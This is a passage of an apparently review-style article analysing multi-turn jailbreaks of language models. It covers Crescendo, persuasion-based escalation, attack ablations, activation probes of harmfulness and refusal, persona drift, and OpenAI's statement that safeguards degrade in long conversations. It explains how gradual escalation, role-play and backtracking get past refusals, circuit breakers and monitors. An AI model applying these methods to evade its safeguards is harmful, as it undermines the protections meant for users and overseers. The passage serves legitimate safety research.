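If the multi-turn attacks were evenly divided, each model faced about 466 of them, which gives a success rate near 11% a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The order among most of the Claude models and the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 could easily change if the tests were repeated. The jump for Gemini 3 Pro is much too large to be chance, but it could depend on the choice of attacks or on how the original testers judged success. Conley and Chang did not recheck those judgments.

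### Why the rankings changed

The obvious explanation is that the two kinds of test require different abilities, so a model could do well on one and poorly on the other. To refuse a single prompt, a model has to recognize a problem in one message. Over several turns, it also has to connect requests that look harmless separately and keep refusing when the user rewords a request it has already refused.

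But the attacks differed in technique as well as length. The single-prompt set used techniques such as impersonation and light paraphrasing. The multi-turn set used five strategies, including role-play, splitting a request into parts and gradual escalation. A model that is unusually weak against impersonation would do badly on the first set and might look safe on the second. That could explain some of the Nova results even if longer conversations don't make those models safer. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes.

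The breakdown by strategy suggests that a strategy's success depends heavily on the model it targets. Averaged over all the models, success rates ranged only from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Gradual escalation, the strategy most like Crescendo, was the least successful of the five on average, so the overall multi-turn rates are not a good estimate of the rates for gradual steering.

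*APort Vault* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attempts to get AI agents that handle payments to make unauthorized transfers. Attacks using forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts, while success rates for most other kinds of attack hardly changed. This one technique therefore accounted for most of the average multi-turn effect, and testing the same models with a larger share of forged-receipt attacks would have produced a larger average effect.

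Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, but lowered its single-prompt rate by only ten points. A ranking that lists models only by name can therefore hide a large difference between two versions of the same product.

### From success rates to real misuse

None of these tests measures how often real users try such attacks. Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts and warn that their rates don't estimate real-world prevalence. Suppose an attack succeeds 25% of the time in a test, and at the same rate on a service with a billion conversations. It will succeed 250 times if one conversation in a million is an attack, and 25,000 times if one in ten thousand is.

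The amount of harm is just as uncertain. A success rate usually counts each broken rule equally, whether the output is a string of insults or instructions for a weapon. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labelers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed. This is a reasonable test of whether safety training worked, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used the answer or that the information was unavailable elsewhere.

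The Cisco test also left out the filters and system prompts that a deployed service might add. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That may well be right, but the experiment did not measure how much the guardrails help.

### Why advance testing is hard

A developer can give the same list of single prompts to every new model. In a scripted conversation, however, the second message may make no sense after the new model's first reply. If the library assistant writes about a lighthouse keeper instead of a bookkeeper, a prepared question about the bookkeeper's accounts no longer applies.

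Russinovich and colleagues took questions that had worked on one model and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. On one task, producing political misinformation, the reused questions still succeeded at least 90% of the time. On some other tasks they almost never succeeded, even though questions written for the target model worked better. A developer who relied on the reused questions could have concluded that the model was safe for those tasks. The human conversations from Scale AI have the same limitation when used as a fixed test, because each message was written in response to a particular model.

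A developer also can't prepare a message for every possible reply. If a user has five possible moves at each turn, a ten-turn conversation can go in 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, ways. At one conversation per second, trying them all would take 113 days for a single forbidden request. Models also vary their replies to the same message. If each message could lead to either of two meaningfully different replies, there would be ten billion possible conversations.

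An attacker doesn't need to try every sequence of moves. If each reply reveals whether the last move helped, and the attacker can go back after a bad one, trying all five moves at each of the ten turns and keeping the best would take at most 50 messages. Real replies give less reliable feedback, and the best move now may lead to a dead end later, but the example shows why backtracking and scoring each reply are so useful to an automated attacker.

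Developers can test a random sample instead. If none of 300 randomly chosen conversations succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such conversations would. But almost 98,000 of the 9,765,625 possible conversations could still succeed, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose among them at random.

Russinovich and colleagues therefore propose using their automated attacker as the test, so that the messages adapt to each new model. The result depends on the attacker's skill. GPT-4 sometimes refused to write the attacks, and *ADVERSA* likewise reports that its attacker's training limited how well it could carry out multi-turn strategies. When Russinovich's team retried by hand the nine tasks on which their automated attacker had failed, they succeeded at all of them.

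## Experiments on whether the earlier turns matter

Attackers usually succeed more often over several turns than with one prompt, and there are two plausible explanations. The earlier turns may weaken the model's resistance, because its own cooperative replies are part of the input when it answers the final request. Or a longer conversation may give the attacker more tries and more information about what to try next. In the library, the questions about historical mysteries might make the assistant more likely to name *The Salt Ledger*, or they might only help the reader find a wording that would have worked as an opening message.

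Comparing single-turn and multi-turn success rates can't show whether the earlier turns matter, because a multi-turn attack also gets more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025), which tested an automated attack, reports success rates of 86% over five turns and 35% with a single turn. Five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so extra tries alone could explain the whole gap. But if a model always complied with the same 35% of requests and never with the rest, repeating the requests wouldn't raise the success rate, and extra tries would explain none of the gap.

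*MultiBreak* allowed one try per request and still found more failures in conversations than with single prompts. Repeated tries therefore can't explain the difference, but a separate program wrote the single prompts, so the wording differed as well as the number of turns. A cleaner test changes the earlier turns while keeping the final request the same, or changes only the number of tries.

### Changing the history but not the request

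Russinovich and colleagues tested a short Crescendo conversation on Llama 2 70B. They asked first for a brief history of English profanity, then for a history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph "using it". Next, they left out some of the messages and measured how likely the model was to comply with the last one.

| Messages sent | Chance of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
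| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word | Under 1% |

The opening message made a large difference, even to the third request, when the model had already written about the word. But the last row shows that the attack also depended on the user not naming the word, which was possible only because the model had already named it. Earlier turns can therefore help an attacker by allowing a vaguer final request, as well as by making the model more compliant.

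The team also cut the model's second reply to its first sentence and restored the rest one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each added sentence, except when the sentence contained a reminder that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the chance still reached 100% without it. Removing other influential sentences gave similar results, so the effect came from the reply as a whole.

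These tests used one old model and one mild example. The percentages are also rough because they are based on only the first word of the reply. "Sure" counted as compliance, and "I" counted as refusal because this model usually starts refusals that way.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, also kept the final request fixed. The model complied much less often when they shuffled the earlier exchanges. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, especially when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced the opening exchange. Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts this effect of refusals.

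Shortening the history also reduced compliance, but not steadily. Keeping the last two exchanges produced less compliance than keeping only the last one. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation becomes a distraction once the opening is gone. A test that removes turns may therefore also make the remaining ones harder to follow.

### Agreeing to a milder request first

Researchers working with the Wharton School ran much larger experiments on seven principles of persuasion from psychology. One principle, *commitment*, underlies the foot-in-the-door tactic that Crescendo resembles.

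The first experiment, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), consisted of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. When a user asked the model to call them a jerk, it complied 19% of the time. This rose to 100% when the user had first gotten the model to call them a bozo.

Another part of the experiment roughly checks whether any friendly exchange would have worked. The user first asked for help with an unspecified task and said there was unlimited time. The model agreed to help, but then complied with the "jerk" request only 13% of the time. A general promise of help apparently had no effect, so the earlier turn may need to resemble the later request. The earlier turn can also work by adding pressure, since compliance rose to 85% when the user said there were only 60 seconds.

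*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. The requests were about how to make six regulated drugs or chemicals. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total. A language model rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated fairly well with those of two human raters (0.73).

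The test of commitment compared 9,000 conversations using the persuasive version with 9,000 using the control. First asking about an easier, related substance raised the average compliance rate from 47% to 83%. Across all seven principles, the rate rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

This is good evidence that an earlier turn can have an effect of its own. In each conversation, the user followed a prepared script and asked for the forbidden answer only once, so the persuasive version gave the user no extra attempts and no chance to adapt to earlier replies.

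It is less clear which feature of the earlier turn mattered. In the published example, the control conversation has no earlier turn, so the effect could come from the model's having agreed, from related chemistry in the context, or from both. The test of another principle, reciprocity, provides weak evidence that agreement matters. In that test, the user supplied instructions for a related substance instead of getting the model to write them, and the model complied 24% of the time in the control version and 31% in the persuasive one, compared with 47% for the bare question. But the wording also differed in other ways, and a user who supplies such instructions may look more suspicious.

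The size of the increase also depends on the choice of requests. Meincke and colleagues deliberately picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. These requests fall on the steep part of the curve that Bigelow and colleagues describe. The same opening might increase compliance much less for a request that a model almost always refuses.

### Removing the history but keeping the tries

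If multi-turn attacks worked only because they allow more attempts, they should work just as well without the earlier exchanges in the model's context. Li and colleagues tested something close to this with STAR, their automated multi-turn procedure, by removing the dialogue history so that Llama 3 8B received each prompt separately.

Removing the conversation history lowered the success rate by 25.5 points, more than removing any other part of the procedure. The researchers conclude that the failures can't be attributed to isolated prompts. But the full procedure had a success rate of 94% on the same model and set of requests. If that was the starting point, about 68% of the requests still succeeded without the history, or nearly three quarters of the original successes. The result suggests that both the earlier turns and repeated single prompts contributed, and by this count the repeated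 prompts accounted for most of the successes.

Those single prompts differed from plain requests because they kept the procedure's softened wording and the role it gave the model. Removing the role lowered the success rate by 17.8 points, but a user can also describe a role in a single message.

Removing the procedure's retries lowered the success rate by 19.7 points, nearly as much as removing the history did. But the retries also kept refusals out of the conversation, so this drop combines the effect of losing extra tries with the effect of leaving refusals in the history.

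### Limiting the number of tries

The reverse test keeps the conversation but reduces the number of tries. *MT-JailBench* did this with five multi-turn attacks and 159 requests from HarmBench. In the generous version, each attack used its original settings and could have up to 50 exchanges with the model in total. In the strict version, it had at most 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, and it couldn't restart a failed conversation. The table shows the success rates for two of the four models tested.

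| Attack | GPT-4o, generous | GPT-4o, strict | GPT-5, generous | GPT-5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |

ActorBreaker succeeded less than half as often on both models. It normally switches to a different approach when one fails, so much of its published success came from trying several approaches. X-Teaming and Chain of Attack also succeeded much less often, especially on GPT-5. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, and its small gains could easily be due to chance with 159 requests.

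These figures can be compared between budgets but not between attacks, because each attack used its own judge. Under the strict budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 79.3% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree on each success. By the same measure, Crescendo had the highest success rate on three of the four models, and X-Teaming had the highest on GPT-5.

Even the strict budget of ten exchanges leaves room for several failed messages and rewordings. Crescendo's stability therefore shows that it doesn't need 50 exchanges, but it may still need retries.

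*MT-JailBench* also swapped parts of Crescendo for parts of the other attacks, one at a time. Replacing the method of writing messages had the largest effect and substantially reduced success. Replacing the methods for rewording a failed message and for deciding when to retry or restart had moderate effects.

Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the model's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. The team suggests that this may explain the difference. If so, adapting to replies matters, but we still don't know whether it helps because a reply gives the attacker information about what works, because the reply becomes part of the text that the model reads next, or both.

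Repeated attempts can be effective even without a new strategy each time. In another experiment, the team ran Crescendo's message writer many times with the same general strategy, relying on random variation to make the conversations differ. It reached a high success rate within a few runs. X-Teaming's writer, which used a different strategy in each run, improved more slowly and ended at about the same level.

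*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared attackers that adapt a single prompt with attackers that adapt over several turns. Neither kind was consistently better across its three tasks and five models. But the multi-turn attackers always found new failures in later turns, so a developer who tests only single prompts would miss some failures even where the overall success rates are similar.

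### Putting a conversation into one prompt

If a conversation works because of its content and not because it unfolds in stages, its messages should also work when sent together. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the 537 successful human conversations published by Scale AI's team and combined the user messages from each into a single prompt, using three fixed formats and leaving out the model's replies.

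| Model | Original conversation | Range for the three formats | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Each single-prompt format changed the success rate by between −7.8 and +14.3 points relative to the original conversation. The gain of up to 17.5 points emphasized in the paper's abstract comes from the last column, which compares the most harmful of three replies with a single reply to the conversation. On Llama 3 70B, every format had a lower success rate than the conversation, but taking the most harmful of the three replies gave a higher one, so the single prompt's apparent advantage there came entirely from having three tries.

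The same thing happened with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens text for harmful content. It let through 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on the format. The single prompts looked harder to detect only when the best of the three formats was counted for each conversation, which raised their rate to 71.0%.

The result also depends on what counts as success. The table counts any reply that scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and single prompts often got some harmful content out of a model. If only a score of 1 counts, the single prompts did worse than the conversations in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and format. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations reached that score, compared with between 15.6% and 22.9% of the single prompts.

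On the other hand, the test may have disadvantaged the conversations, because nobody adapted their messages to the new models. A single prompt that works as well as an old conversation might still work less well than an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. Some tactics also can't be converted to a single prompt. For example, Ha and colleagues found that telling a model to continue from its own refusal seems to need a real conversation, since a first message has no earlier refusal to refer to.

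A single prompt doesn't remove all of the context either. In these formats, the model answers the messages in order within one long reply, so its earlier answers are already part of the context when it reaches the last request. If a library reader sent all four questions about crime fiction at once, the assistant would still sketch the bookkeeper story before naming a similar book. The experiment shows that an attack often doesn't need separate turns, but the model's own earlier text may still matter.

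### Replaying only the later messages

Another way to look for unnecessary turns is to delete them. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks of up to five turns and replayed only the later messages, word for word, in a new conversation where the model wrote new replies.

The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that must be replayed for the attack to get its original score from the judge again. The *effective-horizon ratio* is this number divided by the original number of messages. For a five-message attack, the ratio is 0.4 if the last two messages are enough and 1 if all five are needed.

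The main tests covered two kinds of automated attack, one that searches during the conversation and one that learns from training. For two-turn attacks, the average ratios were 0.73 and 0.68. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5, when the final message is enough by itself, or 1, so the final message was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. For attacks of three or more turns, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. A larger test with 1,500 requests produced 111 successful five-turn attacks, with an average ratio of 0.51.

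So about half of the messages were enough to repeat a success. But Wei and colleagues point out that the deleted turns may have been necessary for finding the later ones. Suppose the library reader's last message describes a harbor bookkeeper whose accounts won't balance and asks for a similar novel. That message might work in a new chat, but the reader could write it only because the assistant had invented the bookkeeper in an earlier reply.

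The ratio also doesn't show that the first half of a conversation has no effect on the model. Model replies vary, so a short replay can succeed by luck, and the ratio uses the shortest one that works. In a hypothetical five-turn attack where every message matters equally, replaying only the last message might succeed 20% of the time, the last two 40%, and so on up to 100% for all five. If a researcher tried each length once and recorded the shortest success, the average ratio would be 0.50, almost exactly the figure in the larger test. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays could give more robust estimates. Such replays would also show whether an early message made success more likely.

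These results seem to conflict with the Crescendo test on Llama 2, where leaving out the first of three messages reduced the chance of compliance from 99.9% to 17.3%. The type of message may explain some of the difference. A request for a paragraph "using it" means little without the earlier messages, while a message that restates its subject can be understood on its own. A low ratio for one kind of attack therefore may not hold for gradual steering in general.

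### How both explanations can be right

Earlier turns and extra tries can both raise the chance that a request succeeds, and the measured effect of the earlier turns depends on how many tries are allowed. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of success without any history and a 40% chance after a well-chosen one. On a single try, the history makes success four times as likely. With ten independent tries, the chances of at least one success become 65% and 99%, and with thirty they become 96% and nearly 100%. Experiments on the same model can therefore accurately show a large effect of history when they allow one try and a small effect when they allow thirty.

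The experiments fit this pattern fairly well, although they used different models and requests. The Wharton scripts allowed one try at the forbidden request, and the earlier exchange had a large effect. STAR allowed many tries, and most of its attacks seem to have succeeded with no conversation history.

The two effects also reinforce each other, because an attacker who backtracks after a refusal gets both another try and a chance to build a better history. This makes it impossible to give one general figure for how much of multi-turn success comes from context. The balance also differs between attacks, for example between ActorBreaker and Crescendo.

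Strong evidence shows that earlier text can change a model's answer, since the effect appears even in fixed scripts. The evidence that an attacker needs many small steps is much weaker, because one earlier exchange was enough in the Wharton experiments and many longer attacks still worked with fewer messages or in one prompt. None of these experiments isolated the effect of gradualness, which would require varying the size of the steps while keeping the starting point, the final request and the number of tries the same.

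## Measurements of the model's internal activity during a conversation

A model's replies alone don't show what changes inside it during a conversation. Researchers can record the internal activations of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and compare them from turn to turn. They want to know whether a long conversation keeps the model from detecting the harm in a request, or whether the model detects it and answers anyway. Almost all of this work uses models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, because the companies that make the leading commercial models don't release the weights.

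### Turning activity into a score

The usual method starts like activation steering, with the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of texts, here harmful and harmless ones. This difference is called a *direction*. Instead of adding it to the activations to change the model's behavior, the researcher uses it as a scale for measuring a new text:

score = h · (average for harmful texts − average for harmless texts)

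Here *h* is the list of activations for the new text, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on harmful texts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The direction is (2, 0), so the harmful average scores 6 and the harmless average scores 2. A new text with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the harmful average. Its second activation doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second number. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations for every token at each layer, or stage of its computation.

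The score also depends on which token the researcher measures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared two positions in three small chat models. At the last token of the user's message, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model refused them. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that precede the reply, refused requests had similar activations whether or not they were harmful. On Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

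The team tested whether the two directions had different effects by asking the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to their activations pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore register a request as harmful without refusing it. Some jailbreaks had this effect, though persuasive rewording sometimes made a model register a harmful request as harmless. All of these tests used single prompts.

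### The model's reply looks more harmless

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, took similar readings during Crescendo attacks. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it protected by *circuit breakers* (called RR in Scale AI's tests with human attackers). Circuit breakers change the model's activations on harmful text so that the model can't continue normally. The developers of the defense had reported that new single-prompt attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the protected model, compared with 64.2% against the unprotected one.

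The automated judges didn't always apply the team's definition of success, so the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand for the detailed analysis. They kept the final reply fixed and varied how many of the most recent turns the model read with it. In the library example, the recommendation of *The Salt Ledger* would stay the same word for word. The model would process it first with only the reader's last message before it, then with one earlier exchange added, and so on up to the full conversation.

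The team trained a small neural network, rather than using a difference of averages, to classify each token's activations as typical of harmful or harmless text. They trained it on 2,400 single exchanges of each kind, and it was more than 99% accurate on held-out data. That figure may be too high, because the team seems to have split the data by token, which would put parts of the same reply in both the training and test sets.

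As the researchers restored more turns, the network tended to classify less of the final reply as harmful. With the full conversation in place, the reply looked more like harmless text than harmful. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share classified as harmful rose again, although the reply hadn't changed. This plausibly explains why circuit breakers failed. They learned to react to the activations that harmful text produces in single exchanges, but the same text produced different activations at the end of a Crescendo conversation.

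Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much the model's own earlier replies mattered. The readings barely changed when they put the whole history into one user message, so it made little difference whether the model or the user appeared to have written the earlier text. When they prevented the final reply from drawing on the earlier replies, it looked more harmful in the readings for some conversations. The effect was much smaller in others, probably because the user's messages alone were enough to make the final reply look less harmful.

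The sample is very small, with five conversations tested on one model and its hardened copy, and all five attacks had succeeded. There were no harmless conversations of similar length for comparison, so the drift could occur in any long exchange. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their network may have detected some difference other than harmfulness between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations.

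### The user's message looks more harmful

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) later covered more models and more kinds of attack in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with three automated attacks: Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which approaches its target through a network of related fictional characters. They built their directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, matched by topic so that the subtraction would remove the topic and leave the harmfulness, then tested them on 100 goals from another collection.

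AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In activity measured at the end of the user's message, harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones over successive turns, most clearly with Crescendo and ActorAttack.

To find out where this signal came from, Husieva and Alvarez gave the models four versions of the context. The last column shows what each version would look like in the library.

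| Condition | What the model reads | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole conversation so far | All the questions and replies about crime fiction |
| No context | Only the latest user message | The final question, asking for a similar title |
| Neutral context | Harmless filler turns, then the goal stated directly | Questions about opening hours, then a direct request to recommend *The Salt Ledger* |
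| Compressed context | The whole conversation in one user message | The crime-fiction conversation pasted into a single message |

The no-context condition tests whether the latest message looks harmful by itself. The neutral condition distinguishes the effect of the message coming late in a conversation from the effect of what came before it, and the compressed condition removes the boundaries between turns. Full context gave the clearest separation, and removing or compressing the history generally made it worse, so the signal depended partly on the earlier turns. Some defenses already try to use such information. *NeuroFilter* (2026), for example, tracks how activations change between turns.

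It is less certain that the signal is harmfulness. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may simply be more explicit. The harmful conversations were also attacks, while the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so a direction could partly detect the style of an attack program. Some evidence supports this. Directions built from one attack method usually worked less well on another, and those from X-Teaming were nearly at right angles to the rest.

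The harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the refusal-related direction. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. But they built the refusal-related direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, not refusals with acceptances. Both groups consisted of harmful conversations, so subtracting one from the other would remove much of the harmfulness they shared and should produce weak alignment. Zhao and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, because they used actual refusals and changed the activations directly.

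### How the two results fit together

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that harmful conversations looked more harmless as they went on, while Husieva and Alvarez found that such conversations became easier to recognize as harmful. The results are compatible because Bullwinkel's team measured internal activity on the model's reply, and Husieva and Alvarez measured it on the user's message. For example, the library reader's last question could register as an attempt to get a forbidden title, while the assistant's answer registers as an ordinary recommendation.

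The two studies also made different comparisons. Bullwinkel's team asked whether a reply resembled harmful text from single exchanges, whereas Husieva and Alvarez asked whether harmful conversations scored higher than harmless ones at the same stage. Suppose that over ten turns the average score falls from 6 to 4 in harmful conversations and from 5 to 1 in harmless ones. Both groups have moved towards the harmless end, but the wider gap makes them easier to tell apart. Taking both measurements in the same conversations, including harmless ones, would test this explanation.

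Information that researchers can extract from activations sometimes has little effect on what the model writes next, so even a very clear signal in the user's message wouldn't prove that the model uses it when choosing a reply.

### Gradual or sudden change

In the Crescendo conversations, the largest fall usually came when the researchers restored just one earlier exchange. This may overstate that exchange's effect, because the last message of a Crescendo attack can be too vague to make sense alone, so the reply would look odd as well as harmful.

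Li and colleagues, who developed the STAR procedure, found an even sharper change in Llama 3 8B's refusal reading, which was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after one turn of the attack, 0.08 after two and about −0.01 after three. About 94% of the fall came in the first turn. That turn also gave the model a role and softened the request, so a single message might have produced much of the same fall.

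Attacks seem able to succeed without a low refusal reading. The reading stayed well above zero in the strongest X-Teaming and ActorAttack conversations, yet these methods succeeded against the same model 85.5% and 79.0% of the time on HarmBench requests, not far below STAR's 89.0%. Low readings occur in harmless conversations too, such as technical discussions and creative writing, so a monitor that relied on this reading alone would raise many false alarms.

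### Drift from the assistant's usual character

Some researchers track the character a model is playing rather than harmfulness. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal activity behind this kind of drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

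Each model answered 240 questions in 275 different roles, then answered the same questions in its normal character. The *assistant axis* is the model's average internal activity in its normal character minus the average across the roles it fully played. Roles such as consultant and reviewer fall near the assistant's end of the axis, and roles such as ghost and bard fall near the other end.

The team then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each kind of subject. The tested models' internal activity stayed within the assistant's usual range during help with coding and writing. It drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

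The drift depended on more than the length of the conversation. A statistical model using only the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The current message therefore seems to matter more than the model's previous position, although the earlier conversation influences what the user writes. Drift can also reverse. After Qwen had taken on the role of an unethical information broker, a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

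To see whether position on the axis is related to harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end, the more often the model gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the squared correlations). The angel and demon roles, for example, were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

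There is some evidence that drift helps cause harmful replies. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the assistant's end, harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a role fell by nearly 60%. *Social Priors* (2026) applied a similar limit to models that had shifted away from the assistant after further training on descriptions of AI users, but this barely changed what the models endorsed or how much money they transferred in a test of cooperation. *Many Are My Names* (2026) more cautiously uses a similar direction only to measure role-play, without assuming that it is the one direction that represents the assistant.

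Coding conversations may be less stable than Lu and colleagues' results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and measured behavior rather than activations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. They changed mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Summarizing the earlier context didn't reliably restore a model's usual character.

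### When a direction changes its meaning

All these measurements rely on the assumption that a direction means the same thing throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that it may not, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of an assistant giving wrong answers, a harmless kind of counterexample prompting. Scores along the direction reversed, so false answers now scored as true.

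The direction may have measured which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true, so Lampinen and colleagues built a new direction using both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The new direction remained fairly stable for general facts, but in role-play conversations about the model's consciousness and about chakras, scores for questions on those subjects still reversed. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. The researchers interpret the changes as the model adapting to a role, not as a lasting change in what it knows.

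This makes the findings about harmful conversations harder to interpret. If a direction found with single prompts changes its meaning during a role-play, a falling score might mean that the model now represents the reply as harmless, or that the score no longer measures harmfulness. Directly changing the activations doesn't always show which is true, because in some of the DeepMind tests the same change had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

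The reversals were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version and nearly absent in the 4-billion version. The harmfulness studies all used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they may understate how unstable such directions are in the much larger models that most people use.

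## Observations of deployed systems

Experiments and internal measurements can show that a conversation changes a model's behavior, but they don't measure how often this happens on commercial services. The companies that run those services hold nearly all the conversations, so outsiders mostly depend on what the companies choose to disclose, what their employees tell journalists and what careless attackers leave online.

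### Safeguards in long conversations

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The New York Times had just reported on a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in a crisis, but doesn't name the family.

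OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Presumably the safety training has less influence on the replies as the context fills with other text.

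OpenAI's admission is some evidence of the problem, because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a fault and can read conversations that nobody else can. But OpenAI did not report a failure rate, the conversation length at which failures begin, or a comparison with short conversations on the same subject. People who talk to a chatbot about suicide for weeks may be in greater distress than people who mention it once, so length may not be the only cause.

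This can happen even when nobody is trying to get around a rule, just as the models in Geng and colleagues' experiments drifted without an attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive all day and night. ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations and studying how a model could respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. It was also adjusting filters that had underestimated the severity of some content. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 scored 91% on suicide-related responses, up from 77%, and was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging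 conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further updates meant to help the model notice risk that emerges over time.

These are the company's own tests, and how reassuring a figure like 95% is depends on whether it measures single replies or whole conversations. If each reply had a 95% chance of being acceptable, and replies failed independently, a conversation with 20 difficult replies would have only a 36% chance of containing no failure, compared with 95% if the figure covered whole conversations. Neither reading gives a failure rate for ordinary use, since most conversations are much easier than the ones in such a test.

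### Logs that attackers left behind

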